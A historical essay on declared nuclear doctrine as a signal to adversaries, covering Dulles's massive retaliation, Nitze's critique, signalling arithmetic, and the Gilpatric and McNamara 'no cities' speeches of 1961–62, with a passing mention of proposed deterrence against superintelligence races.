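# Declared nuclear doctrine as a message to the adversary, from the Cold War to AGI deterrence

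## What declared nuclear doctrine is and how it differs from war plans

A state's nuclear doctrine consists of the principles that govern when, how and against what it would use nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons keep much of their doctrine secret, but most publish part of it in speeches, official reviews and formal pledges, partly to explain themselves at home and partly to influence rivals. The United States issued many such statements during the Cold War while its officers drew up secret war plans. Washington has since declassified enough of those plans for historians to compare them with the public statements, and the two often differ. The comparison has gained a new use since 2025, when several writers began proposing published threats to deter states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

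### Words, plans and purchases

"Nuclear policy" can mean several things, and a government can change one of them without changing the others. The historian Olav Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) separates American strategy into four levels, two of which are declaratory policy and employment policy. Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons, such as a pledge never to use them first. Employment policy is the guidance and the war plans, mostly secret, that govern how the weapons would be used. The best-known American example is the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the plan for general nuclear war from 1961. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes a report on the SIOP that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote during the Berlin crisis of 1961, covering the plan's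 targeting and the destruction that a war over the city would have caused.

Acquisition policy determines which weapons a government buys and how many. One possible rule is to buy only enough to threaten the enemy's cities. In *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting* (2023), the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that opposes such threats, reports that advocates of them dismiss any further capability as "overkill" and a waste of money. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an attacker's society after absorbing its attack, and in the 1960s it served largely as a buying rule of this kind. Njolstad's remaining level is deployment policy, which covers where the weapons are and how ready they are. Until 1950 President Truman kept every American bomb in civilian custody, and in an emergency crews would have had to fly the parts to forward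 bases and assemble them there. Assembling the standard bomb of 1948 took 39 men more than two days.

These levels diverge because different people set them, at different times, often without seeing each other's papers. Truman would not tell his military planners how many bombs the country had, so several of their war plans listed far more Soviet targets than there were bombs to hit them.

Counterforce means targeting the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces. From 1949 American planners gave top priority to the Bravo mission, the destruction of Soviet forces able to deliver nuclear weapons against the West. Countervalue means targeting the enemy's cities and industry. The first tentative American plans, of 1946 and 1947, were countervalue plans for a massive air strike on some twenty Soviet cities, meant to paralyse the enemy's will and bring an early surrender. The labels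 describe the planner's aim, and a government can describe the same strike in more than one way, because many of the factories and headquarters on a military list stand inside cities and one bomb can destroy both.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with forces that survived a first strike, such as missile submarines that the attacker failed to find. *Miscalculated Ambiguity* (Franklin 2010), an American air force officer's study of declaratory policy, lists among the constants of American policy the need for forces that can do "unacceptable damage" even to an enemy that strikes first. A first strike is easy to confuse with first use, which means only being the first to use any nuclear weapon. In Romeo, another mission of the early 1950s, American forces would have used small nuclear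 weapons on Soviet armies advancing into Western Europe. If the Soviet armies had used only conventional weapons, this would have been first use but not a first strike, because the targets were troops and artillery.

### Massive retaliation and Nitze's distinction

The practice of comparing public doctrine with actual policy grew out of a dispute over one speech. On 12 January 1954, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, addressed the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. Much of his speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954), was about money. He said security was costing over $50 billion a year, with a projected deficit of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954, because the United States had been trying to meet every attack where the enemy chose to make it. He noted that householders lock their doors but rely on a system able to punish burglars instead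 of posting an armed guard in every home. The administration had therefore decided to depend primarily on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

Dulles did not mention nuclear weapons in that sentence, and he also told the audience that local defence would always be important, but as Njolstad remarks, the message was unmistakable. The general impression had been that Truman reserved the bomb for a massive Soviet assault on the United States or its main allies. Now even a very limited attack might bring a devastating nuclear response if Washington judged that its security was at stake. The press and critics called this policy "massive retaliation".

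The National Security Council (1953), the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defence officials, had set out the secret policy behind the speech in a paper numbered NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953, about ten weeks before the speech. Much of it matches the speech. The Council wanted a strong military posture "with emphasis on the capability of inflicting massive retaliatory damage", and held that the main deterrent to an attack on Western Europe was the evident American determination to use that capability. But it also wanted American and allied forces ready to move quickly against aggression and hold vital areas. The Council thought the United States would probably have to fight if China or the Soviet Union attacked Indochina or Formosa (now Taiwan), but left open whether it would fight there or strike at the aggressor's armed forces as a whole.

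The Council was also franker than Dulles about how long the threat would last. It expected that, as general war grew more devastating for both sides, the threat to start one would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". It still advised making clear to Moscow which actions would almost certainly lead to general war, so that neither side blundered into one. The public and secret versions therefore agreed fairly well on Europe. But the government was about to make a public threat that it privately expected to weaken at the edges of the American alliance system, where threats were least credible.

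Even within the government, the paper was ambiguous. It stated that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Within weeks, Smith (1953) informed Eisenhower in the *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense departments disagreed about what that sentence meant. A foreign reader who had stolen the paper would also have struggled to interpret it.

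Paul Nitze, who had run the State Department's planning staff until June 1953, was a guest at Dulles's speech. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he was flabbergasted and wrote a private critique, which the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson soon drew on in public. Nitze answered the comparison with burglars by arguing that, by Dulles's logic, a town that cannot afford enough policemen can make do with "the capability of burning the entire town down". He also pointed to Korea, where Stalin let the North attack the South in June 1950 even though the United States had a practical monopoly of deliverable atomic bombs.

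Korea is weaker evidence against Dulles than it looks. In 1948 the National Security Council had approved NSC-30, which advised against declaring in advance whether the president would use atomic weapons. Dulles could therefore argue that the American arsenal failed to deter the 1950 invasion because it came without a stated threat. Nitze's broader objection is harder to answer. He held that a blanket threat of nuclear attack was not believable, and that it drew money and attention away from conventional forces, which would be a believable threat.

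In March 1954 another critic explained the disbelief more fully in an essay that Teaching American History reprints as *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954). The critic argued that the threat works reliably only for a country with a monopoly or vast superiority in nuclear weapons. Once the other side can "retaliate against the retaliation", carrying out the threat means accepting nuclear attack at home for the sake of a distant border. The policy also left the government with fewer choices. Earlier it could have ignored a local attack, resisted it on the spot, or bombed its source, but with ground forces cut, it would often be unable to resist on the spot. The critic granted that the threat might stop most open attacks, but could imagine a crisis in Central Europe important enough for Moscow to run the risk. The critic also thought that bombing Moscow was not a workable response to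 a communist revolution in Italy.

Two years later, in "Atoms, Strategy and Policy" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1956), Nitze separated two senses of the word policy. Action policy is the set of guidelines that a government believes should and will govern what it does in a given contingency. Declaratory policy is what it states for political and psychological effect. Later writers kept the term declaratory policy and divided action policy into employment, acquisition and deployment policy. Nitze accepted that nuclear weapons influence small conflicts, comparing them to queens on a chessboard, which may never take a piece but still decide whether a pawn can safely advance. He objected to a declaration that no longer matched what the government would do.

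### Who reads a published doctrine

Dulles gave one speech to at least five sets of readers, and each needed something different from it.

- The adversary looks for the line that it must not cross and for signs of bluff. Dulles wrote for this reader when he warned that an aggressor "must know that he cannot always prescribe battle conditions".
- Allies want a promise firm enough to protect them, without being dragged into a nuclear war that they had no part in deciding. Dulles mentioned the danger of "panic among our friends".
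- Congress votes the money and, under the American constitution, declares war.
- The armed services read doctrine as a forecast of their budgets. The new policy came with the elimination of three active Army divisions and a cut of 100,000 in naval personnel.
- The public pays the taxes, supplies the soldiers and would be under the bombs. Dulles offered it lower costs and troops coming home from Korea.

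TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) reported that, ten weeks after Dulles's speech, "a confused discussion about what he meant" had spread across the country. Officials told Congress and the allies that instant retaliation would need their consent, and told the Army and the Navy that conventional weapons still mattered. Eisenhower said the doctrine was not new, while Dulles maintained, more modestly than before, that it was. At a press conference that TIME reported in *Emphasis on Capacity*, Dulles insisted, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly", and explained that the essential thing was the capacity to do so.

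Each of these answers made sense for its audience but weakened the threat. Retaliation that waits for the consent of Congress and a dozen allies is not instant. The administration also could not reassure Congress without Moscow finding out, since the answers appeared in the same newspapers as the speech. A text vague enough to satisfy everyone would have avoided the embarrassment, but it would have given the adversary less information.

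Allies sometimes take the harder line in these disputes. In May 1962 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defence, told NATO ministers of a plan to spare cities at the start of a nuclear war, and he repeated it publicly at Ann Arbor in June. The Europeans, especially the French, objected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they preferred massive retaliation because they wanted any attack on Europe to trigger the full American nuclear force automatically.

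Later evidence suggests that foreign readers also differ in how closely they read. Franklin compared the likely reception of the 2010 American policy statement in Japan, India and Iran. Allies under American protection could become very anxious over a change of wording. States in India's position paid much less attention to the wording and watched for "say-do" gaps between declared policy and what happened to the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Nuclear Doctrine and Missing the Point*, a comment written just before that statement appeared, added that governments heavily discount each other's doctrines, but that the same texts carry weight at home. The Energy Department had asked Congress for a factory that could make plutonium cores for 250 warheads a year, could not justify the number, and lowered it to 125 and then 80. A declared doctrine can reach the enemy indirectly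 when it changes what a legislature will pay for and the enemy then counts the weapons.

### How words can inform an enemy

An enemy has reason to doubt declared doctrine. Declaratory policy "controls no instruments, makes no irrevocable commitments, and lacks the binding force of law", the analyst Joshua Pollack wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *N, FU* (2009). Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and could make it just as easily if it were false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would harm a bluffer too much to be worth making.

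The difference can be put into numbers, here invented ones. Suppose a reader in Moscow thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington would carry out a certain threat. Picture 100 governments in Washington's position, of which 30 mean it and 70 do not. If the threat costs nothing, all 100 make it. Hearing it tells the reader nothing, and the estimate stays at 30%. Now suppose that bluffing is expensive enough that only one bluffer in five tries it. The 30 sincere governments make the threat and so do 14 of the others. Of the 44 threats, 30 are real, so the estimate rises to 30/44, or about 68%. In general, if *p* is the estimate beforehand and *b* the share of bluffers who make the threat, the estimate afterwards is

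*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

Whether 68% is enough to deter depends on the stakes. If the reader would gain *G* by attacking when the threat is empty and lose *L* when it is real, attacking is a bad bet once the chance that the threat is real exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are equal, that threshold is 50%, so the costless threat fails to deter and the costly one succeeds.

The stakes in a nuclear crisis are seldom equal. If an enemy would lose nine times as much from nuclear war as it could gain from the move it is considering, a chance of war just over 10% is enough to deter it. An enemy that already puts the chance at 30% is deterred by the weapons themselves, and a declaration adds little. But if the enemy initially sees a 2% chance of nuclear war over a small, distant territory, even a threat that four bluffers in five would avoid raises its estimate only to about 9%, which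 is still too low. Thomas Schelling makes the same distinction in *The Art of Commitment*: some threats persuade by themselves, some need work to make them persuasive, "and some are bound to look like bluffs". Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches was believable in itself, but a threat of massive retaliation over Indochina was not.

A government can make a bluff harder to sustain by backing its declared doctrine with visible action. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that a government that promised not to use nuclear weapons first could pile boulders on the doors of its missile silos. This would barely hinder a government with no wish to launch quickly, but would seriously hinder one planning a surprise attack. The boulders would also avoid disputes over wording. Some strategists would treat an enemy as having "introduced" nuclear weapons into a war merely by moving them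 or raising their alert level, so two people could both endorse "no first use" and mean nearly opposite things by it.

The other answer is audience costs, the scholarly term for the political damage, such as humiliation, that a leader risks by abandoning a public commitment. This risk keeps some bluffers from speaking, which is the filter in the example above. It can also change what the speaker does later, because a leader who might have backed down now has a reason to follow through. Pollack thought reputation alone was weak support for a no-first-use pledge, and wanted the pledge written into an executive order that war planners would have to follow.

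Audience costs arise only when the audience can see a breach, so they are a poor guarantee that a government will follow its declared nuclear doctrine. Voters can notice that a president broke a promise to defend an ally, but not that the target list contradicts last year's speech, because the list is secret. A government can live with that contradiction for decades without political consequences. Vague wording reduces the political risk further. Dulles's January text was vague enough that he could explain in March that he had promised only a capacity to retaliate.

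Even a statement that is easy to make can inform an adversary when both sides want to avoid an accidental war. For this reason, the National Security Council advised telling Moscow which acts would almost certainly start a general war, since a Soviet leader who did not want one would be glad to know. But Washington had an incentive to claim it would fight over slightly more than it really would, and Moscow could work that out.

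### Three questions for each case

Declared doctrine succeeds as a message only if the adversary's leaders notice it and understand it roughly as intended, believe that it matches the speaker's real plans, and change the weapons they build, the plans they write or the risks they take because of it. Each step needs its own evidence. Soviet officers could understand a speech perfectly and think it a trick, or believe it and go on building weapons exactly as before. They could also change course for unrelated reasons.

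American records can show what Washington meant to convey and whether its plans matched, but evidence of how Moscow understood the message lies mostly in Soviet documents and memories. Without them, it is hard to tell whether massive retaliation deterred an attack. Dulles credited the Korean armistice of 1953 to the aggressor's fear that the fighting might spread beyond the limits it had chosen. If he was right, the warnings that worked came before his speech of January 1954 and concerned a war already under way. Njolstad observes that most people in the field took deterrence to depend on how Moscow judged American will and capability, and that this assumption would be "extremely difficult even in retrospect to falsify". The absence of a Soviet attack after the speech is equally consistent with Moscow believing Dulles and with its having no plan to attack.

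## 1961 and 1962: the Gilpatric speech and McNamara's proposal to spare cities

### The war plan Kennedy inherited

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Eisenhower's last secretary of defence approved the first SIOP, SIOP-62, on 2 December 1960. It took effect on 15 April 1961, three months after John F. Kennedy became president. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes the plan using a declassified Air Force history. Planners at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, chose 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. They wrote 16 options, which differed mainly in warning time. Under option 1, the crews on alert would launch at once. Under option 16, commanders would have 28 hours to launch everything.

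Kaysen (1961), an economist on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, pointed out in a September report that the planners had a single target list mixing air and missile bases with cities. More warning would only enlarge the same attack, letting them go further down the list and hit more of the targets twice.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Kennedy on 13 September 1961, and the text survives as *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). It gives 1,060 aim points and 14 options, slightly different from the figures in the Air Force history. Analysts had started with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut them to 3,729 installations, many close enough together for one weapon to destroy several. The United States could launch about 1,000 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons with 15 minutes' warning, and 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons, about three for each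 aim point, with 14 hours or more.

The Chiefs also told Kennedy that he could order commanders to withhold attacks on any category of target, including cities. But they warned of "grave risks", because later waves of aircraft depended on the damage done by earlier ones, and nobody could rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out. The plan, they said, was "designed for execution as a whole". Kennedy therefore had the option of sparing cities on paper nine months before McNamara publicly proposed it, though the Chiefs advised against using it.

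*U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) reports one official forecast, which also included the deaths of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Eisenhower had tried to bring war planning under control, and according to the National Security Archive he remarked that his first report on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". In 1961 McNamara went to Strategic Air Command's headquarters at Omaha to review the targeting. He remembered his "shock and amazement" that the alternatives were basically all-out plans. He came away wanting a president to be able to launch part of the force and change its targets quickly, and this led to the speeches of 1962.

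### July 1961: Khrushchev reads a speech as an ultimatum

Before those speeches, the administration had two lessons in how Moscow read public statements, the first of them over Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the Western powers to sign a German peace treaty that would turn West Berlin into a "free city". If they refused, he threatened to sign one with East Germany alone, which would give the East Germans control of the roads and air routes into the city. Kennedy answered in a broadcast on 25 July 1961. He asked Congress for some $3 billion more for defence, a larger army and the power to call up reserves, and he promised to defend Western rights in the city.

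Two days later Khrushchev gave his interpretation to John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, who was visiting him. According to the Soviet record, in the University of Maryland's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that Kennedy "sort of tentatively declared war on us, rather, presented an ultimatum". As Khrushchev understood it, the United States would go to war if he signed the treaty. He said he would sign anyway and "answer war with war", and that Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey would be destroyed and Kennedy would be the last American president.

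McCloy had not read the speech, so he was a poor interpreter of it. He said that Kennedy had called up only a few thousand reservists, which was nothing like a mobilisation, and that Kennedy expected Khrushchev to sign the treaty and was worried instead about losing American rights in Berlin. A threat to fight if Khrushchev signed the treaty would have been different from a threat to fight if he blocked the road to Berlin, because he could sign without blocking the road. Khrushchev told McCloy that he would also guarantee access to the city, though without violating East German sovereignty.

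Khrushchev may have been exaggerating on purpose. He asked McCloy to carry his words to Kennedy, and his outrage at an "ultimatum" shifted the blame for any war away from him. He was calm about practical matters. He supposed that he would not enlarge the Soviet army, since missiles and hydrogen bombs would decide the outcome, and he accepted an invitation to visit Wall Street on condition that the United States did not start a war. But the call-up of reservists and the extra spending made him treat the speech as more than talk. When McCloy played down the call-up, Khrushchev answered that the president "did not announce a mobilization to shout 'hurray'", and he brought up the extra billions himself.

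On 13 August the East Germans began building the Berlin Wall. It shut in their own people but left Western access to West Berlin open, and Khrushchev never signed the separate treaty. He may have acted this way because he understood what the United States would fight to defend, but his most urgent problem may have been the number of East Germans leaving through Berlin, so the speech can explain only part of his behaviour.

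### October 1961: Gilpatric discloses the balance

Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, an idea Khrushchev had encouraged for years by boasting of his missile factories. Within weeks of taking office, McNamara found that the United States was ahead. He said so to reporters at a session he thought was off the record. They published it, and Republicans called, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be held again.

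On 21 October 1961 the administration deliberately publicized its nuclear strength. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had some 600 heavy bombers, six missile submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, it could strike back with at least as much destructive power as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

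Most declaratory statements require the adversary to trust the speaker's intentions, but Gilpatric's speech depended little on trust. Khrushchev knew exactly how many missiles he had, and he could tell from the speech that the Americans knew too. He could therefore see that he could no longer frighten Washington over Berlin with weapons that did not exist, even if he believed nothing Gilpatric said about American resolve.

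Two days later, at the Communist Party's congress in Moscow, the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, replied publicly. He accused Gilpatric of threatening force with Kennedy's approval and declared that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. On 30 October Soviet scientists exploded the largest bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric's speech, and had dropped his year-end deadline for a German treaty the same day, so the speech cannot explain either the test or the concession.

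Better evidence that the message got through comes from the following summer. On 25 July 1962 Khrushchev spent five hours with the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, whose report appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev told him that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, which came close to admitting what Gilpatric had claimed. He also insisted that he could camouflage bases like anything else, and he repeatedly complained about the U-2 spy plane. Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and that his greater concern was probably "to conceal his relative weakness".

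By then Khrushchev had already decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Many historians count the exposure of Soviet nuclear inferiority among his motives. If they are right, he believed the disclosure, and it pushed him towards a more dangerous move. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986*, McNamara argued that the missiles did not change the military balance, because neither side could use its nuclear weapons to advantage before or after they arrived.

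### What McNamara told the ministers and what he told the students

McNamara presented the new American strategy in secret to NATO's foreign and defence ministers at their meeting in Athens on 4–6 May 1962. William Kaufmann, a RAND Corporation strategist who had long argued for sparing cities, wrote most of the text. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1962) revealed almost nothing about the strategy and did not mention cities. The ministers announced that the United States would go on supplying nuclear weapons for the alliance's defence, that it had committed Polaris missile submarines to NATO, and that members would exchange information about the role of nuclear weapons. They had also "reviewed the action that would be necessary" if NATO had to use its nuclear defences.

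In June McNamara gave an unclassified version to graduating students at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Historians usually date the speech to 16 June, but one reprint gives 9 June and another 9 July. The wording below comes from McNamara (1962), *“No Cities” Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara*.

McNamara said that, "to the extent feasible", the main military aim in a nuclear war "stemming from a major attack on the Alliance" should be to destroy the enemy's forces and not its civilian population. He was announcing counterforce targeting as policy.

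The second element was the reserve. McNamara said that even after a massive surprise attack, the alliance would keep enough striking power "to destroy an enemy society if driven to it". The Polaris submarines were well suited to this because an enemy could not easily find them. The reserve turned a targeting preference into an offer. The United States would leave Soviet cities alone at first but keep the means to destroy them, giving Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities".

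McNamara was harshest about allies' own arsenals. He called small nuclear forces operating independently "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Using such a force against a great power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide", and the chance that it might be used independently would invite an attack on it. A controlled war needed one target list and one chain of command, because an ally that bombed Moscow on its own authority would destroy the bargain to spare cities.

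In the last part of the speech, McNamara asked for more conventional troops. He said NATO needed them for situations in which a nuclear response would be inappropriate "or simply not believable". The Pentagon was now making the same complaint that Nitze had earlier made about Dulles.

The ministers in Athens had heard much of this in similar language, but McNamara had also given them estimates of the deaths in a war in 1966. If both sides attacked only military targets, about 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans would die. If the Soviet Union also attacked cities and industry, about 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans would die. He was also franker in Athens about battlefield nuclear weapons, and doubted that NATO could use them without provoking a Soviet nuclear reply and a wider war.

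The best argument for the proposal is that the difference between the two cases is 50 million American lives. But even the better case would have been a greater catastrophe than any in American history. The students were not given these numbers and heard only that the strategy gave "some hope of minimizing damage" and that everyone "would suffer deeply".

### McNamara's later account

Twenty-four years later, in an interview for a television series, published as WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said he had meant the Ann Arbor speech to send three messages. The main one was that the United States wanted NATO to give up massive retaliation and meet a conventional attack with conventional forces for as long as it could. The other two were for the Soviet Union. One was that both powers had an interest in limiting a war, and that the United States hoped to do so by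 firing only at military targets and using far fewer warheads than it had. The other was that independent nuclear forces such as the French one were dangerous, and that the United States would not let France trigger the use of the American arsenal.

McNamara justified his proposal to spare cities by the nuclear balance at the time, which he remembered as about 6,000 American strategic warheads to 300 Soviet ones. He later thought his speech had suited, at most, "a very narrow window in the nuclear age". By 1986 he thought it "absolutely impossible" to limit a nuclear war.

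McNamara's account needs checking against the documents. In the same interview he said he did not think the early war plan had included China, which cannot be right if planners expected it to kill 104 million Chinese. He also remembered his offer as gentler than it was. In 1986 he spoke of an opening exchange of "a relatively small number of warheads", but at Ann Arbor he had promised "a centrally controlled campaign against all of the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities", which a Soviet general would have read as a plan to disarm his country. His claim that he was partly addressing Moscow is much more reliable, because the speech's sentence about giving an opponent an incentive makes no sense otherwise.

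His figures are less precise than they appear. The Chiefs' briefing gave 3,267 as the number of weapons the SIOP force would carry in its initial attack, which makes the ratio closer to 11 to 1. The argument below holds for either ratio.

### Why the offer suited one side

On McNamara's figures, if the United States sent three warheads at each of the 300 Soviet ones and destroyed 90% of them, the Soviet Union would have 30 warheads left. The United States would have used 900 and have 5,100 left. The 90% is invented for the example.

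A Soviet leader who accepts McNamara's rule must now aim the 30 warheads at American military forces. According to the Chiefs' briefing, the SIOP force would fly from 112 bases. If every Soviet warhead arrived and each destroyed a different base, 82 bases would remain, with most of the American arsenal. The Soviet Union would have used all its warheads, its last means of hurting the United States, and would only have reduced American superiority.

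The same 30 warheads matter a great deal if they are aimed at cities. McNamara said that even a few of the 300 would kill millions of Americans if they landed on target, and that no responsible president would accept this. So the Soviet force was useful only for threatening cities, and McNamara asked Moscow to give up that threat. The United States could give up attacking cities at the start of a war and still have many other uses for its weapons.

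The best defence of the offer is that Moscow could hold the 30 back as a threat. Firing them at American cities would bring thousands of warheads down on Soviet ones, so a Soviet leader whose cities were still standing would have a strong reason to wait and bargain. McNamara was hoping for this, and a frightened government might well have seen the sense in it.

But waiting is attractive only if the 30 warheads will survive. McNamara had announced that the United States would attack all the important Soviet nuclear forces, so American crews would be hunting the survivors while Moscow waited. A Soviet leader who had lost ten of the 30 would have a reason to use the rest before he lost more. To hold back, he would also need to stay in touch with his own forces through a nuclear attack and recognize, from radar and broken telephone lines, that the Americans were sparing cities. He might not be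 able to tell, since many bases stood near cities.

McNamara partly saw this. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviets were beginning to protect their missile sites with hardened shelters, McNamara answered that if so, "thank God". Alsop printed the remark and Senator Everett Dirksen called for McNamara's resignation. McNamara reasoned that Soviet leaders who expected to lose their 300 warheads would be tempted to fire them first in a crisis. Leaders who expected some to survive could wait, and might even join in sparing cities. By this reasoning, the bargain needed a Soviet force that could survive an American counterforce attack, even though a counterforce strategy aims to destroy that force.

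### Why it could look like preparation for a first strike

A force aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons does the most good before the enemy has fired them. If the United States strikes before any Soviet launch, with the same invented 90% success rate, it destroys 270 of 300 Soviet warheads and faces the other 30. If the Soviet Union fires 200 first and keeps 100, the American reply destroys 90 of those it kept. The United States then faces 210 warheads, the 10 that survive and the 200 already on their way, so its strike has removed 30% of the danger instead of 90%.

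Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, discussed retaliatory strikes on missile sites in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. If the enemy had already fired three-quarters of its missiles, he said, three-quarters of the places the Americans hit "would be empty holes", and he doubted that anyone's reconnaissance was good enough to pick out the full ones. Asked whether an effective counterforce strategy necessarily meant a first-strike capability, he said the two were hard to distinguish. A first strike needs enough warheads to be sure of destroying everything, while retaliatory counterforce needs good information about what is left. A foreign government can count another country's warheads more easily than it can judge the quality of that information.

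McNamara said he was talking about a war that began with "a major attack on the Alliance", but he did not say that the attack had to be nuclear. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional invasion was succeeding. A Soviet reader could therefore take his speech to mean that, if fighting broke out over Berlin, the first American nuclear move might be an attack on all the important Soviet nuclear forces.

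The passage about allied arsenals would have worried Soviet leaders more. McNamara said that a weak force, vulnerable or inaccurate and aimed at cities, might not deter at all and could invite a pre-emptive attack. He was criticising France, but in 1962 the Soviet force able to reach the United States was also comparatively weak, mostly unprotected and useful mainly as a threat to cities, so his argument, if sound, applied to the Soviet Union too.

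The secret record on American intentions is mixed. The Air Force requested missiles "as part of a first-strike force". McNamara quoted the request in a highly classified memorandum to Kennedy in November 1962, but told him that no number of missiles would produce such a force and that he would be against it even if it were possible. Air Force commanders had talked of 10,000 Minuteman missiles and their chief had asked for 3,000, but McNamara recommended 1,000, which is the number the United States bought.

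Other officials had looked at striking first, however. Kaysen's report of September 1961 also sketched a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range nuclear forces as an alternative to SIOP-62. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Marcus Raskin, 1986*, Raskin, another member of the National Security Council staff, discusses how such a proposal arose during the Berlin crisis. SIOP-62 could also be launched pre-emptively, and planners had assigned the ballistic missiles one set of targets for retaliation and another for pre-emption. Burr describes a pre-emptive launch as one made on unmistakable warning of a Soviet attack, so American planners thought of it as self-defence. But its success would depend on hitting Soviet weapons before they left the ground, and Soviet leaders would have found it hard to distinguish from a surprise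 attack.

Soviet leaders could not read McNamara's memorandum or the American war plan. They had to judge American intentions from his speech, a U.S. force several times the size of their own, and Gilpatric's boast about that force eight months earlier. They could reasonably conclude that the United States might strike first, which was not the message McNamara intended. Soviet generals interviewed decades later said they had feared an American first strike in a crisis.

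### Moscow, London and Paris respond

Khrushchev replied to McNamara's proposal on 10 July 1962 at a disarmament congress in Moscow. He called it monstrous and said it would legalise nuclear war and the killing of millions. The British Foreign Office kept a file of the coverage, and its catalogue entry at History Commons describes McNamara's speech as "heavily attacked in the Soviet press".

By itself this proves little about what Soviet leaders believed. The only threat they had was to American cities, and agreeing that civilised powers spare cities would have weakened it. They therefore had good reason to denounce the proposal whether or not they thought it sincere. Material in the same file also suggests caution in using Soviet newspapers as evidence. After Khrushchev gave an interview to visiting American editors that July, the *New York Times* found that the Soviet press had altered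 the Americans' answers to make them friendlier to the Soviet government.

Khrushchev's private remarks are better evidence than his public ones because they had no foreign audience. Notes of a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 1 July 1962 show him calling the idea of not targeting cities aggressive. He said the Americans wanted people to get used to the thought that nuclear war would happen. So he had noticed McNamara's speech within weeks and understood its literal content, but he took it as an attempt to make war thinkable, and nothing suggests that he treated it as a genuine offer.

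Soviet military writing supports the same conclusion. In 1962 a group of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii published *Military Strategy*, the first full Soviet textbook on the subject in decades. They wrote that in a nuclear war the Soviet Union would strike the enemy's nuclear weapons, economy, government and troops at the same time. They had finished the book before McNamara spoke at Ann Arbor, so it was not a reply to him. But it shows the difficulty he faced, because the war they described left no room for holding some targets back in order to bargain once missiles were flying.

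*Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of McNamara, describes outrage at the speech among allied officials in London and Paris, who believed that Washington was trying to take away their independent control of their own weapons. They had reason to believe this, since McNamara's "relatively weak national nuclear forces" could only mean the British and French ones. According to TIME's *NATO*, the British already had their own bomb and were not interested in a joint NATO force, and Charles de Gaulle was too busy building France's bomb. A week after the speech, McNamara explained that he had not meant the British, whose bombers worked to a common plan with the Americans. He could not say the same of the French, and in 1986 he observed that they had not forgotten the speech "to this day".

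The French feared that threatening to fight a careful war, sparing cities, might make such a war seem bearable to Washington, and that it would be fought in Europe. More conventional troops could not remove this doubt. American officials worried instead that nobody believed a threat that amounted to national suicide. They argued that a controlled response would deter better because a president might really carry it out.

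Americans made both arguments too. According to the introduction to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*'s reprint, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, the public feared that limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Wiesner's interviewer understood that he had warned McNamara over breakfast, before the speech, about inconsistencies in it, but he refused to discuss the matter when she raised it. Military planners revising the SIOP to allow for McNamara's idea had a narrower doubt, noting that nobody could know whether the Soviets would accept the reasoning and plan accordingly.

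### McNamara retreats

Shapley writes that McNamara had been backing away from the policy practically since he announced it. On 1 December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* printed an interview in which Alsop presented the strategy as the "Doctrine of Controlled Response". By then, Shapley writes, the strategy had brought McNamara nothing but problems.

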